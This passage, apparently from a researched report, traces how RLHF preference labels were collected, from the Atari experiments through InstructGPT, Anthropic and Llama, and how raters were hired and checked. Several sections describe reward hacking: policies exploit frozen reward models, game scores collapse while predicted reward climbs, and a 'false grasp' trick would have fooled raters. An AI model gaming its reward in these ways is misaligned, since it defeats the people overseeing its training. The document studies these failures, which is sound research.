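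A public reproduction of OpenAI and DeepMind's method taught at least one of the same behaviors, using human preferences to train an agent to drive level with the other cars in Enduro. It used synthetic preferences for Pong.

Researchers still label their own experiments. In *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning several objectives from preferences, two of the authors acted as teachers, and each answered 200 questions about a simulated running robot in under 30 minutes. One favored speed, and the resulting policy took long, bounding strides. The other favored calm, low-effort movement, and the resulting policy moved in a low crouch. The paper cites earlier studies that also used authors as teachers and treats the result as proof that the method can work with human feedback, leaving independent participants to future work. Using the authors is a sensible way to check that an algorithm works at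 all, but it doesn't show how much explanation other people would need.

### Which parts of the method mattered?

Christiano and colleagues also tried removing or changing parts of the method one at a time. They used only synthetic labels for these tests, 700 per robot task and about 5,500 per game, so the results don't measure the effect of human error.

Choosing pairs on which the reward models disagreed was less useful than expected, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. The robots learned much less well when the oracle gave the true total reward of each clip instead of a preference, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much that the totals are hard to predict. In the games, where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

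Comparing clips was much more useful than comparing single frames, which would have required many more comparisons to get the same results on the robot tasks. A longer clip helped more per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand what was happening in even a very short clip, so making it shorter saved hardly any time. Beyond a certain length, the time to answer grew in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true, which lasted one to two seconds.

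The most important test was to collect all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout. The reward model then learned only part of the true reward, and a policy that maximized that part could behave bizarrely. The Pong agent, for example, played endless rallies. An untrained Pong player constantly misses the ball and seldom scores, so the early clips probably showed many points being lost and few being won.

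Leike and colleagues attribute this to human feedback stopping too early, but in the paper's test the labels came from an oracle that never made a mistake, so better raters would not have helped. Christiano and colleagues concluded that labeling should continue alongside training. This was inconvenient for anyone hiring raters, because the raters had to be available for as long as the agent was learning.

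### Short clips and human time

Akrour and colleagues asked their user to judge whole demonstrations, and needed no more than about 30 answers for any task. Christiano and colleagues calculate that they collected about 100 times as many comparisons using less than 10 times as much human time, so each answer must have taken less than a tenth as long.

A demonstration by Akrour and colleagues lasted 3,000 steps for the pole on a cart and up to 30,000 for the bicycle, while an Atari clip lasted 25 steps. Because they mostly used a program in place of a human user, the ratio of human time is best read as an estimate of what their method would have required.

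It would be wrong to conclude that short clips are simply more efficient. Akrour and colleagues got by with so few answers partly because their problems were small and they described each demonstration to the learner using features chosen by hand. Christiano and colleagues had robots with dozens of moving parts and games that the agent saw only as pixels, and their reward model had to work out for itself what was relevant. This takes far more labels, and short clips made them affordable. (Their own estimate for 5,000 labels was about $36 in wages.)

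A rater who watches only 1.7 seconds of an attempt can't see whether it succeeded and has to guess whether it is going well. The two clips in a pair also usually began from different situations, unlike those of Wilson and colleagues, so a mediocre player in an easy position could look better than a good player in trouble. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the different starting points make the answers harder to interpret, but they found that the method worked anyway.

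### The 2018 experiments add demonstrations

A year later, Borja Ibarz, Jan Leike and others at the same two companies published *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They wanted to fix two weaknesses of the earlier method. Comparisons convey only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time, and a rater can judge only what the agent happens to do, so if the agent never gets out of a game's first room by chance, every clip shows that room.

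Ibarz and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate a professional game tester, using three to nine recorded games per title. The agent then went through the usual loop of comparisons and practice. They used six of the seven games from 2017, leaving out Space Invaders because they had no recordings of it, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which all require a lot of exploration.

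The largest set of labels for a game was 6,800, and there were smaller sets of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. In the largest, 500 labels came before the main training and the other 6,300 came at a falling rate:

$$\text{labels per step} \propto \frac{5 \times 10^6}{T + 5 \times 10^6}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps so far. The rate is down to half its starting value after 5 million steps and to a tenth after 45 million, near the end of the run. Ibarz and colleagues chose the clips at random, since selecting them by disagreement between reward models had brought no improvement and slowed things down.

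Most of the labels were again synthetic. Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning supplied the rest, for the two largest sets only. They labeled about every six hours. In that time the agent completed about 12 of its 500 rounds of practice (1.2 million steps), so a full run takes more than ten days, although the labeling would take only nine hours at the paper's estimate of 750 labels an hour. Synthetic labels arrived immediately after every round. The difference between human and synthetic results therefore includes the effect of the delay in human labeling, which the paper does not measure separately.

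This was looser than the 2017 arrangement. Raters still had to return throughout training, but the agent could practice for hours at a time without them, and the reward model stayed fixed during each round.

Agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons needed only about 1,000 comparisons to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and they became better than people at Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, however many labels they had. In Enduro, demonstrations made the agents worse because the tester was not very good at the game.

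Human labels led to better results than the oracle's only in Beamrider. Results were similar in most games, but human labels did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the worse results mainly to contractors rewarding their own ideas of good play. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also blame labeling mistakes, to which that game is unusually sensitive.

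The advantage of human labels in Enduro had also disappeared. In 2017, the agent trained on synthetic labels scored zero. Ibarz and colleagues got 1,400 to 1,600 points from synthetic labels, using a different learning algorithm and no demonstrations. The contractors' favorable ratings of near-misses had evidently helped in 2017 because the earlier algorithm was bad at discovering how to pass other cars on its own.

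In Q\*bert, the contractors' labels missed small differences, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two during a clip. But over 1,000 steps, the reward models trained on human labels and those trained on synthetic labels both matched the true score well, so imprecise labels need not do much harm if the errors even out over a game.

### What happens when the labels stop?

Ibarz and colleagues then froze the finished reward model from the best run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. This is a harder test than the one in Pong, because these models had received labels throughout a successful run, while the Pong model had seen only early behavior. The new agent had a good reward model from its first step, which could have made learning easier.

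An agent trained on a fixed reward model never did significantly better than one that trained together with its reward model, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The reward model's scores climbed while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behavior to which the model wrongly gave high reward. The contractors' labels did not cause this. Ibarz and colleagues had only one run per game with human labels, so a reward model picked as the best of several runs must have been trained on the oracle's labels.

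When labeling continued during training, an agent that discovered such a loophole soon repeated it throughout the next set of clips, where the annotator could mark it down. Scores sometimes dipped as the reward model's predictions rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but then recovered. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking, meaning exploitation of errors in the reward, only when the reward model was frozen. They concluded that keeping a person in the loop effectively prevents it in Atari games. Their evidence supports this for behavior that looks bad in a 1.7-second clip, but not for tricks like the false grasp, which a rater would have kept rewarding.

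Later researchers have found the same weakness in other settings. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed that a reward model can look fine based on the performance of the policy trained alongside it and still fail to train a new one. How badly it fails can depend on its design and on which behavior the training data includes. They recommend routinely testing reward models by training a new policy from scratch.

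The failure does not always occur. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) ran this test on reward functions corrected with feedback, and most of them passed. In a glucose-monitoring simulation, though, the new policy got worse when it trained for much longer than the original had. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) froze a reward model trained on observed rewards rather than preferences. In one run, the policy pushed the predicted reward far above any reward it could actually have earned, while its true performance collapsed.

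For language models, it may be possible to keep a reward model current without more labels from raters. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically refits the reward model to the original comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble what the current policy would write. This improved results on summarization and chat. But the method only reweights existing comparisons, so it cannot supply a judgment on a kind of output that no rater has seen.

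## Why did language-model projects move from live labeling to large batches?

Developers moved to batches mainly because they could not check labels properly while the model was training on them. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI built a system that collected labels throughout a language model's training, following a recommendation from the 2017 Atari work. Their raters rewarded copying, and the researchers noticed too late to correct it. They decided to alternate between collecting labels and training instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all later used some form of this approach, working in rounds.

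### A live system for text

Ziegler and colleagues started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. They trained it to continue book excerpts in a happy or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. The posts came from the TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset, where each post includes a short summary by the person who wrote it. The articles came from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, where each article comes with a few sentences of highlights.

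The system sent its four-way choices to Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Labels typically arrived about 30 minutes after the model wrote the sample, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), the post that accompanied the paper. The contractors in the 2018 Atari experiments had labeled only about every six hours.

A formula set the number of labels that had to be in before training could continue:

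$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{T}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts the policy has written so far, $T$ is the total for the run (2 million), $N_0$ is the number of labels collected before training, and $N$ is the final number of labels. Halfway through the run, the bracket equals $1 - 0.5^2$, so 75% of the labels collected during training must have arrived by then. The system kept at least 1,000 queries open throughout.

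The system fitted a reward model before policy training began, then refitted it 19 times, each time after the same number of new labels. Roughly three quarters of the refits fell in the first half of the run, because labels came in faster then. Each refit started from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far.

The style tasks did not need live labeling. When all 5,000 training labels were on samples from the original GPT-2, raters preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for happy text and 86% for descriptive text. Collecting the 5,000 labels live made no real difference, and neither did collecting 20,000.

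Summarization took 60,000 labels, and live collection seemed to help with this task. Raters compared the live-trained model with one trained on 60,000 labels of the original model's output. They preferred the live-trained model's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but its results table gives 64%.) The model trained without live labels also often wrote inaccurate summaries.

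The 64% share is only moderate evidence for this advantage, because noise may strongly affect such comparisons. On Reddit posts, the model trained with 60,000 live labels won only 40% of comparisons against the one trained with 30,000. More labels are unlikely to have made the model worse, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected noise. Training runs vary considerably, and repeating them with human raters is expensive.

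Both sets of 60,000 labels also came through the same system, which the researchers had set up for quick answers because they expected live collection to be crucial. The comparison therefore measures the value of labeling fresh samples, not what raters or their supervisors could have done with more time.

### Summaries made of copied sentences

The raters preferred the live-trained model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the model had mostly learned to copy from the source text.

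The table shows the share of summary sentences that appear word for word in the source, and how many of 30 summaries contained only statements that the source supports. The authors judged the accuracy themselves.

| Summaries from | Copied, Reddit | Copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on 60,000 live labels | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
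| GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on both | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human writers (reference summaries) | 1% | 3% | not counted | not counted |

The model did vary what it copied. Its summaries of news articles began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1% if the article opened with a preamble such as "Fully charged:". In summaries of Reddit posts, it almost never copied an opening "hi" or "hey". But GPT-2 already skipped such preambles before any preference training, so this is weak evidence that the model learned from the labels what matters in a text.

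Raters slightly preferred an even cruder method, which was to take the first three sentences of the source. They chose it over the trained model for 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

One of two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offer is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying. Before training, GPT-2 occasionally copied a sentence. Copied sentences were usually true, so raters chose them, and training made copying more common. The accuracy counts fit this explanation well.

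But accuracy alone doesn't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to the human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Raters may also have taken a shortcut. Seeing that a sentence comes from the source takes much less time than judging a paraphrase, so a rater in a hurry could follow what OpenAI described as the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". This is an inference from the raters' choices, not an observation of how they worked.

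Later evidence supports the shortcut explanation better for Reddit posts than for news. Stiennon and colleagues, who worked more closely with their raters, also found that raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary. Of 20 badly losing references they examined, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were originally highlights on news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

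The 2019 raters may therefore have had good reasons for many of their choices on news. On Reddit, however, they preferred the opening sentences to the human summary for 97% of posts, while openings did poorly with the 2020 raters. The comparison isn't exact, because the later project used a filtered set of posts and different instructions, but the reversal under closer supervision suggests that the 2019 raters were more likely taking a shortcut than making a considered judgment.

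### What made live labeling hard to run?

Two of Ziegler and colleagues' three complaints about the live system were about engineering. Sampling text, collecting labels, fitting the reward model and training the policy ran together, which made the software much more complicated, slowed its development and meant that a bug in any part broke the whole run.

Live labeling also made it hard to improve one component at a time. To find a fault in the reward model, the researchers often had to take it out of the live system, train it alone on stored labels, and put it back.

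The third complaint was that quality control came too late. Scale had to adapt its checks to give very fast answers, and quality was still hard to maintain over a long run. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's labels. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after the run had finished, sometimes long after.

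Live training also undermined one of the checks on raters' work. Scale gave each rater some test questions with agreed answers, using text from the original GPT-2. At first these looked exactly like the real queries, but they became distinguishable as training changed the policy's writing style. A rater could then, in principle, have answered only the test questions carefully.

A live rater could do little about a problem in training, as one accident showed. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to produce what raters liked least. The output stayed fluent because the error also reversed the penalty that keeps text close to the original model's. Since the instructions told raters to reject sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote only that, whatever excerpt it was given to continue. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had ended.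 They suggested giving every rater a way to stop the run, like the cord Toyota's assembly workers can pull to stop the line.

The main proposal was to collect labels in batches and keep the reward model fixed while the policy trained. Labeling each batch could take much longer, which left time to find bad work before any model learned from it. Li and colleagues had already found that batched and live training performed about equally well in simulated dialogues.

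It is less clear that live collection caused the copying. Ziegler and colleagues say live collection made copying harder to detect and penalize, which is plausible. But the instructions did not discourage copying, and slower collection with the same instructions could have produced the same preference for copying. Collecting labels in batches gives researchers a chance to notice the problem and change the instructions before the next batch.

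### The 2020 summaries

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2019 project, adopted the plan of collecting comparisons in large batches. After each batch, they retrained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. They eventually published 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback wrote summaries that raters preferred to the human-written references 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. Raters liked the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback even more.

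The feedback models did better partly because they tended to use most of the allowed length, which let them cover more of the post. Length explains about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, raters still preferred the larger feedback model to the references about 65% of the time.

Batching alone does not explain the improvement over 2019. The researchers also used larger models, trained and monitored their raters closely, and started from a model that already imitated human summaries. The 2019 results suggest that this starting point greatly reduces copying. On Reddit posts, it lowered the share of copied sentences from 71% to 6%, with live labeling in both cases. No experiment changed only the timing of the labels.

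Stiennon and colleagues say they had no systematic scheme for choosing which models' summaries to label for each batch and picked what seemed best at the time. They report training the first reward model on about 10,800 comparisons, the second on 41,900, the third on 47,100 and the fourth on 64,700.

None of the 41,900 comparisons used for the second reward model included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In the final set, about 14,700 comparisons (23%) did. The rest were between human summaries, samples from imitation-trained models, and summaries that a reward model had picked as the best of several such samples. Even this successful project therefore labeled relatively few summaries from the reinforcement-learning policies that its reward models would later have to score.

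Raters' standards might also have changed between batches over months of work. To detect this, the researchers had raters compare summaries from the imitation-trained model with the human references in most batches. The share of choices for each side stayed roughly constant, which suggests that standards were stable, at least for this kind of pair.

### InstructGPT

Researchers next applied the method to almost anything a user might ask. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3. The data went through three stages.

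1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 training prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for the same prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings. This set had about 33,000 prompts.
3. The imitation-trained model practiced on about 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model scoring its answers. Nobody labeled anything at this stage.

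The prompts arrived in rounds. Hardly anyone gave ordinary GPT-3 direct instructions, so contractors wrote the prompts for the first InstructGPT models. Customers then tried early versions on OpenAI's website, and most of the later prompts came from their requests.

Rankings get more out of each reading of a prompt. If a rater ranks $K$ outputs, the result contains

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

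pairs, which is 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. Picking only the best of four, as in 2019, gives at most 2 bits of information. Ranking all four gives up to 4.6.

These pairs are not independent, however, because each of a prompt's nine outputs appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. So they processed all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged the loss over them. The averaging also stops a prompt with nine outputs from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

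Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. In tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

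Most of the people judging these answers had also supplied the training labels, so the result could reflect their tastes. But contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

The second and third stages could in principle repeat indefinitely, with new rankings of the latest policy's answers each time. But most of the comparisons came from models trained by imitation, and only some from policies trained by reinforcement learning, much as in the summarization project.

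### Didn't the Atari experiments rule this out?

Christiano and colleagues concluded from the Pong agent's endless rallies that feedback generally has to be "intertwined" with training. InstructGPT and the 2020 summarization project conflict with this conclusion less than they seem to.

All the Pong labels described an untrained agent. GPT-2, by contrast, could already write a cheerful sentence, and an imitation-trained model can already write recognizable summaries, so early labels cover behavior fairly close to the final policy's. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also keeps the final policy close to it. This would explain why labels on the original model's output were enough for the 2019 style tasks but perhaps not for summaries, where the original model was usually inaccurate.

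Repeated batches also keep part of the benefit of live feedback, because people still see the new policy's outputs and can rate bad ones poorly, though later. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, live labeling can correct the error during the training run, but with batches the policy can exploit it until the round ends. Developers then lose a training run, but they can discard that policy and have people label its outputs in the next batch.

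A shorter interval between batches reduces this loss, and later projects settled on a week or so.

### Weekly rounds

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its labels. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. The first comparisons came from a model that had not yet learned from preferences. The next comparisons came from a system that generated several replies, usually 16, and showed the ones a reward model scored highest. In the last phase, the researchers trained new models about once a week for five weeks and collected 22,000 more comparisons from crowdworkers who chatted with them.

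They call this "iterated online" training and note that their use of "online" is unconventional. Each week they trained a new reward model and a new policy on the accumulated data instead of continuing with the old ones. By the definitions used so far, this is batched collection with short intervals between batches.

The researchers made weekly updates because a reward model is unreliable at high scores when it has been trained on few excellent answers, and better policies produce more of those answers. Training can also make a policy's answers more alike, which reduces the variety in a new batch, so the researchers had crowdworkers talk to several versions at once.

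Bai and colleagues tested whether newer data was better by training one model on about 44,000 early comparisons and another on the same number drawn equally from the three phases, with all other settings identical. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. This is better evidence for fresh samples than the 2019 comparison, since the amount of data can't explain the difference.

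It doesn't isolate the effect of weekly updates, though, because a third of the mixture came from the system that picked the best of several replies. The workforce also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved, so better raters may account for some of the benefit.

New labels also became harder to predict. The final reward model matched crowdworkers' choices on 74% of test data from the first phase, 70% from the second and 67% from the third, because both replies in later pairs tended to be good. The weekly updates did not fix the reward model's misleading scores either, as policies improved during training but not by the amount it predicted.

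Meta worked at a similar pace on a much larger scale, receiving labels for *Llama 2* in 14 weekly batches totaling 1,418,091 comparisons. An average batch had about 100,000, more than the 2020 summarization project's whole published dataset. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had assumed that human data would always be scarce because of its cost.

At first the team also bought demonstrations, but it stopped at 27,540. In a check of 180 examples, the model's answers were often as good as the annotators', so the annotators could spend more of their time on comparisons.

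Over these months the team trained five successive versions of the chat model, and found that working in rounds can cause problems. For the first few versions, they had the previous model write several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward score and trained the next model on it. The third version improved overall but got worse at writing rhyming poems. Training on the best answers from all earlier versions largely fixed this.

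*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six more rounds at Meta, each with new preference labels. Raters compared answers from two different models, and the prompts became more complex as the models improved. Meta trained the reward model on all the labels available at the time. It trained the policy on only the latest batches, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. Old labels were evidently still useful for learning what people prefer, but less useful for correcting the current model's mistakes.

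### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still describe labeling in rounds, but people no longer supply all the labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, human annotators verified a "gold" set of comparisons under a strict protocol, and language models guided by human preferences labeled a larger "silver" set. After several rounds, two reward models selected further data without more human supervision. Most of the comparisons came from more than 40 public collections. The purpose of these rounds was to improve the labels on existing text, not to keep up with a changing policy.

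*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of Meta's work on conversational models already in public use, is closer to the older pattern. The team added preference data in batches and named each reward model after the date of its latest batch. Adding new batches did not worsen predictions on the old ones, but did not noticeably improve them either. The paper interprets this to mean that each batch captured somewhat different preferences, and it attributes the lack of conflict to annotation guidelines that hardly changed. If the batches did capture different preferences, even a large stock of old labels is a poor substitute for a new batch.

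Live collection has also returned as a research goal. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind algorithm that updates both the reward model and the language model as each choice comes in. The algorithm also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to decide which outputs to ask about. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched ordinary offline training on 200,000. The researchers expect the advantage to reach a factor of 1,000 at a million labels, but this is an extrapolation.

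The tenfold reduction applies only to the number of labels and is relative to collecting them once in advance, so weekly batches might already achieve some of it. To get the same reduction with hired raters, a developer would need them to answer quickly and would need a way to catch bad answers before the model learns from them. OpenAI and Scale could not reliably do this in 2019.

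## Who were the raters, and how were they selected and checked?

Most raters were freelancers or contract workers without special expertise, and their numbers were often small. About 40 people labeled the data for InstructGPT, and roughly 20 produced most of Anthropic's 2022 data. OpenAI selected its raters largely for agreeing with its researchers, while Anthropic looked at how well they wrote. By 2026, AI companies were also paying professionals to write grading criteria for their own fields, and language models were doing part of the rating.

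### Three ways to hire raters

People use the word "crowdsourcing" for three different arrangements. On an open marketplace such as Mechanical Turk, anyone who meets the customer's conditions can take a task. A vendor with a managed workforce finds, trains and checks the raters itself, so the researchers deal with a company. Researchers can also train contractors themselves and stay in touch with them, even if an agency recruited them.

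*Nano* (2022), a paper on steering a language model with small amounts of feedback, hired its raters through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Workers had to live in an English-speaking country, hold the site's "Master" qualification, and have at least 50 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 90%. The researchers then chose among them based on their answers to examples with known labels. This last step matters because an approval rate only shows that earlier customers accepted a person's work, which may have had nothing to do with judging text.

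Bai and colleagues also began on Mechanical Turk, with Master workers in the United States. Spot-checks had suggested that data from the general and international workforce was considerably worse, though the researchers did not study this systematically. They evaluated only the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who produced about 80% of the data, and judged how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. They kept working with the ones they selected, invited them to a Slack channel, and banned a few others for very poor data. They also hired freelancers through Upwork. The researchers let the raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

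Bai and colleagues at Anthropic guessed that people who wrote well would also judge the model's replies well. *Cicero* (2018), an earlier study of crowdworkers who argue with each other about the right answer, gives some reason for doubt. It considered a proposal to select workers whose written justifications were more complex than average. Once the researchers had improved the workers' training, the complexity of these justifications had no significant correlation with initial accuracy in a task about relations stated in a text. This is only weak evidence against Anthropic's method, because the task was different and the measure of writing was cruder. But Anthropic's researchers later found that they agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, which they considered poor.

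Ziegler and colleagues (2019) used a managed workforce supplied by Scale. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of human judgments for making language models safer, used one supplied by a company called AIJet. AIJet provided 70 full-time workers, trained them, assigned their work and collected their questions. The researchers had no direct contact with the workers, but they discussed these questions with AIJet almost daily for two months.

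OpenAI's 2020 summarization project and InstructGPT belong to the third arrangement. Christiano and colleagues' contractors also fit there because they could message the researchers directly, although they received little training beyond short instructions and, for Atari, five minutes of playing the game. The contractors in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* fit best there too, since they followed the same rule of judging only what a clip showed.

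Scale supplied people for OpenAI's projects in 2019, 2020 and 2022 but ran the quality control only in 2019, so readers cannot infer a project's arrangement from the vendor's name.

### How Scale filtered its workers

Scale's usual checks were not designed for subjective questions or very fast answers, so it changed them considerably for the 2019 project. The process worked like this:

1. OpenAI gave Scale written instructions and about 100 example comparisons that the researchers had answered themselves.
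2. Scale taught the task to a small number of workers it already trusted.
3. These workers judged a large number of samples from the original GPT-2. When several of them chose the same option, Scale kept the question as a benchmark item, a test question with an agreed answer.
4. Scale mixed benchmark items with the real queries it sent to its freelancers.
5. It kept an estimate of how well each freelancer could answer, and used this to adjust how often the person got a benchmark item.
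6. It removed freelancers who did badly on the benchmark items.

Each question had four options, so someone who guesses gets about a quarter right. The chance of guessing at least seven out of ten correctly is only about 0.35%, so ten benchmark items are enough to expose most guessers. But if one question in five is a benchmark item, a guesser will also have answered 40 real queries by the time they have answered ten benchmark items.

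In the live system, those 40 answers may already have gone to OpenAI and into the reward model. OpenAI could in principle have left them out of the next refit, since each one started afresh. But the policy had meanwhile been learning from the flawed scores, and removing the labels would not undo that. Checking answers in batches before using them avoids this problem. For *BeaverTails*, the researchers accepted the inspected batches only once agreement reached 90%.

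Workers who guess are also the easiest to catch. On four-way comparisons, the 2019 researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, so a single unexpected answer is weak evidence about a worker's quality. Scale partly avoided this problem by choosing benchmark items on which trusted workers agreed, but those were presumably the clearer cases, and a worker could do well on them while using a shortcut on the rest. If the trusted workers preferred copied sentences, as the freelancers did, the benchmark would even have favored workers with the same preference.

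How raters are asked to answer affects how easily they can fool the filter. In an earlier version, raters scored each text from 1 to 10. When most scores were 7 or 8, a rater could apparently pass by giving those numbers without much thought. Two good raters might also use the scale differently, and scores drifted as the policy's writing changed.

Removing weak workers also does not teach the remaining ones anything. In *Cicero*, filtering people on test questions alone did not work, because they never learned the rules of a complicated task. The researchers replaced the test questions with a quiz that both trained and selected people, by introducing the relevant idea before each question and giving feedback after each answer. For *BeaverTails*, agreement rose from 60–70% to around 90% over two months of discussion between the vendor and the researchers. Training workers was only part of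 the reason, because the researchers also realized that their original criteria had been too simple.

### OpenAI trains its own raters

Stiennon and colleagues recruited raters through Upwork and the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge, but trained and checked them themselves. They first compared many summaries on their own. Then they hired a few raters to do the same and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group.

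New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers could stay. The researchers paid by the hour, so raters earned nothing extra by rushing, though the speed requirement put some pressure on slow readers.

In the main task, raters first read each summary without the original post and wrote down what they thought it meant. Someone who has already read the post may not notice that a summary like "Told my boss about my brother and now he won't speak to me" is unclear, because they know who "he" is, while someone who sees only the summary has to guess. Raters then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were.

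Most comparisons went to a single rater, but 10–20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool that other raters also answered. The researchers used the shared questions to calculate agreement rates and showed raters the cases where they had disagreed. The researchers also occasionally labeled pairs themselves to see how closely each rater matched them.

The researchers answered questions in a chat room, where raters could also discuss difficult comparisons. The researchers also held office hours and sometimes talked through disagreements in one-on-one video calls. They kept good raters for the whole project and dismissed those who performed worst. A custom website let the researchers send different comparisons to different people, and let raters explain a decision or object to a question.

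Once this process was in place, leaving out raters with lower agreement rates did not make the reward model more accurate, and including labels that raters were unsure about worked better than omitting them. This suggests that training raters mattered more than filtering their answers, but the project had already dismissed its weakest raters, so these results don't show that filtering is useless.

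Removing inconsistent raters makes a dataset cleaner, but it can also change the preferences the dataset records. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed raters who often answered inconsistently. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions, since removing purely random errors should have changed the averages less.

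Hiring, dismissals and practice could also gradually change the group's standards, which Stiennon and colleagues call labeler drift. The comparisons they repeated from batch to batch showed no clear sign of it, but a shift of one or two percentage points would be hard to see. In a batch of 400 evenly split comparisons, the share favoring either option has a standard error of 2.5 points.

The paper gives agreement rates, so readers can at least assess this process. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on safety testing for mental health chatbots, cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methods sections had no statistics on agreement between raters.

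### The screening test for InstructGPT

Requests to a general assistant can touch on much more sensitive topics than requests for summaries. Ouyang and colleagues therefore wanted raters who could recognize harmful text and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. They tested a pool of candidates in four ways:

- Candidates marked prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political. The researchers compared these marks with their own.
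- They ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement.
- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts that required some tact, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement on the first two tests and an average score of 6 on the writing. The last question, which has no right answer, was included because the researchers wanted the team as a whole to cover many groups but could not legally hire by demographic criteria. They made the final choice subjectively, using anonymized results.

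Two of the four tests measure how closely a candidate's judgment matches that of OpenAI's researchers, and a third depends on the researchers' scores. A candidate who disagreed with them about what is offensive, even for good reasons, would have been less likely to be hired. Whether this is a flaw depends on what raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles: extending the designers' own judgment to cases they have no time for, supplying evidence, and having authority in their own right. Stiennon and colleagues clearly wanted raters for the first role, since they defined a good summary "according to our judgments" and hired raters because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. Selecting people who agree with the researchers makes sense for that purpose, but much less sense if the labels are supposed to show what people in general want.

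Voluntary, anonymous surveys give a rough picture of who ended up doing the work at OpenAI.

| | Summarization (21 respondents) | InstructGPT (19 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 62% | 44% |
| Age | 43% in their twenties, 24% in their thirties | 74% under 35 |
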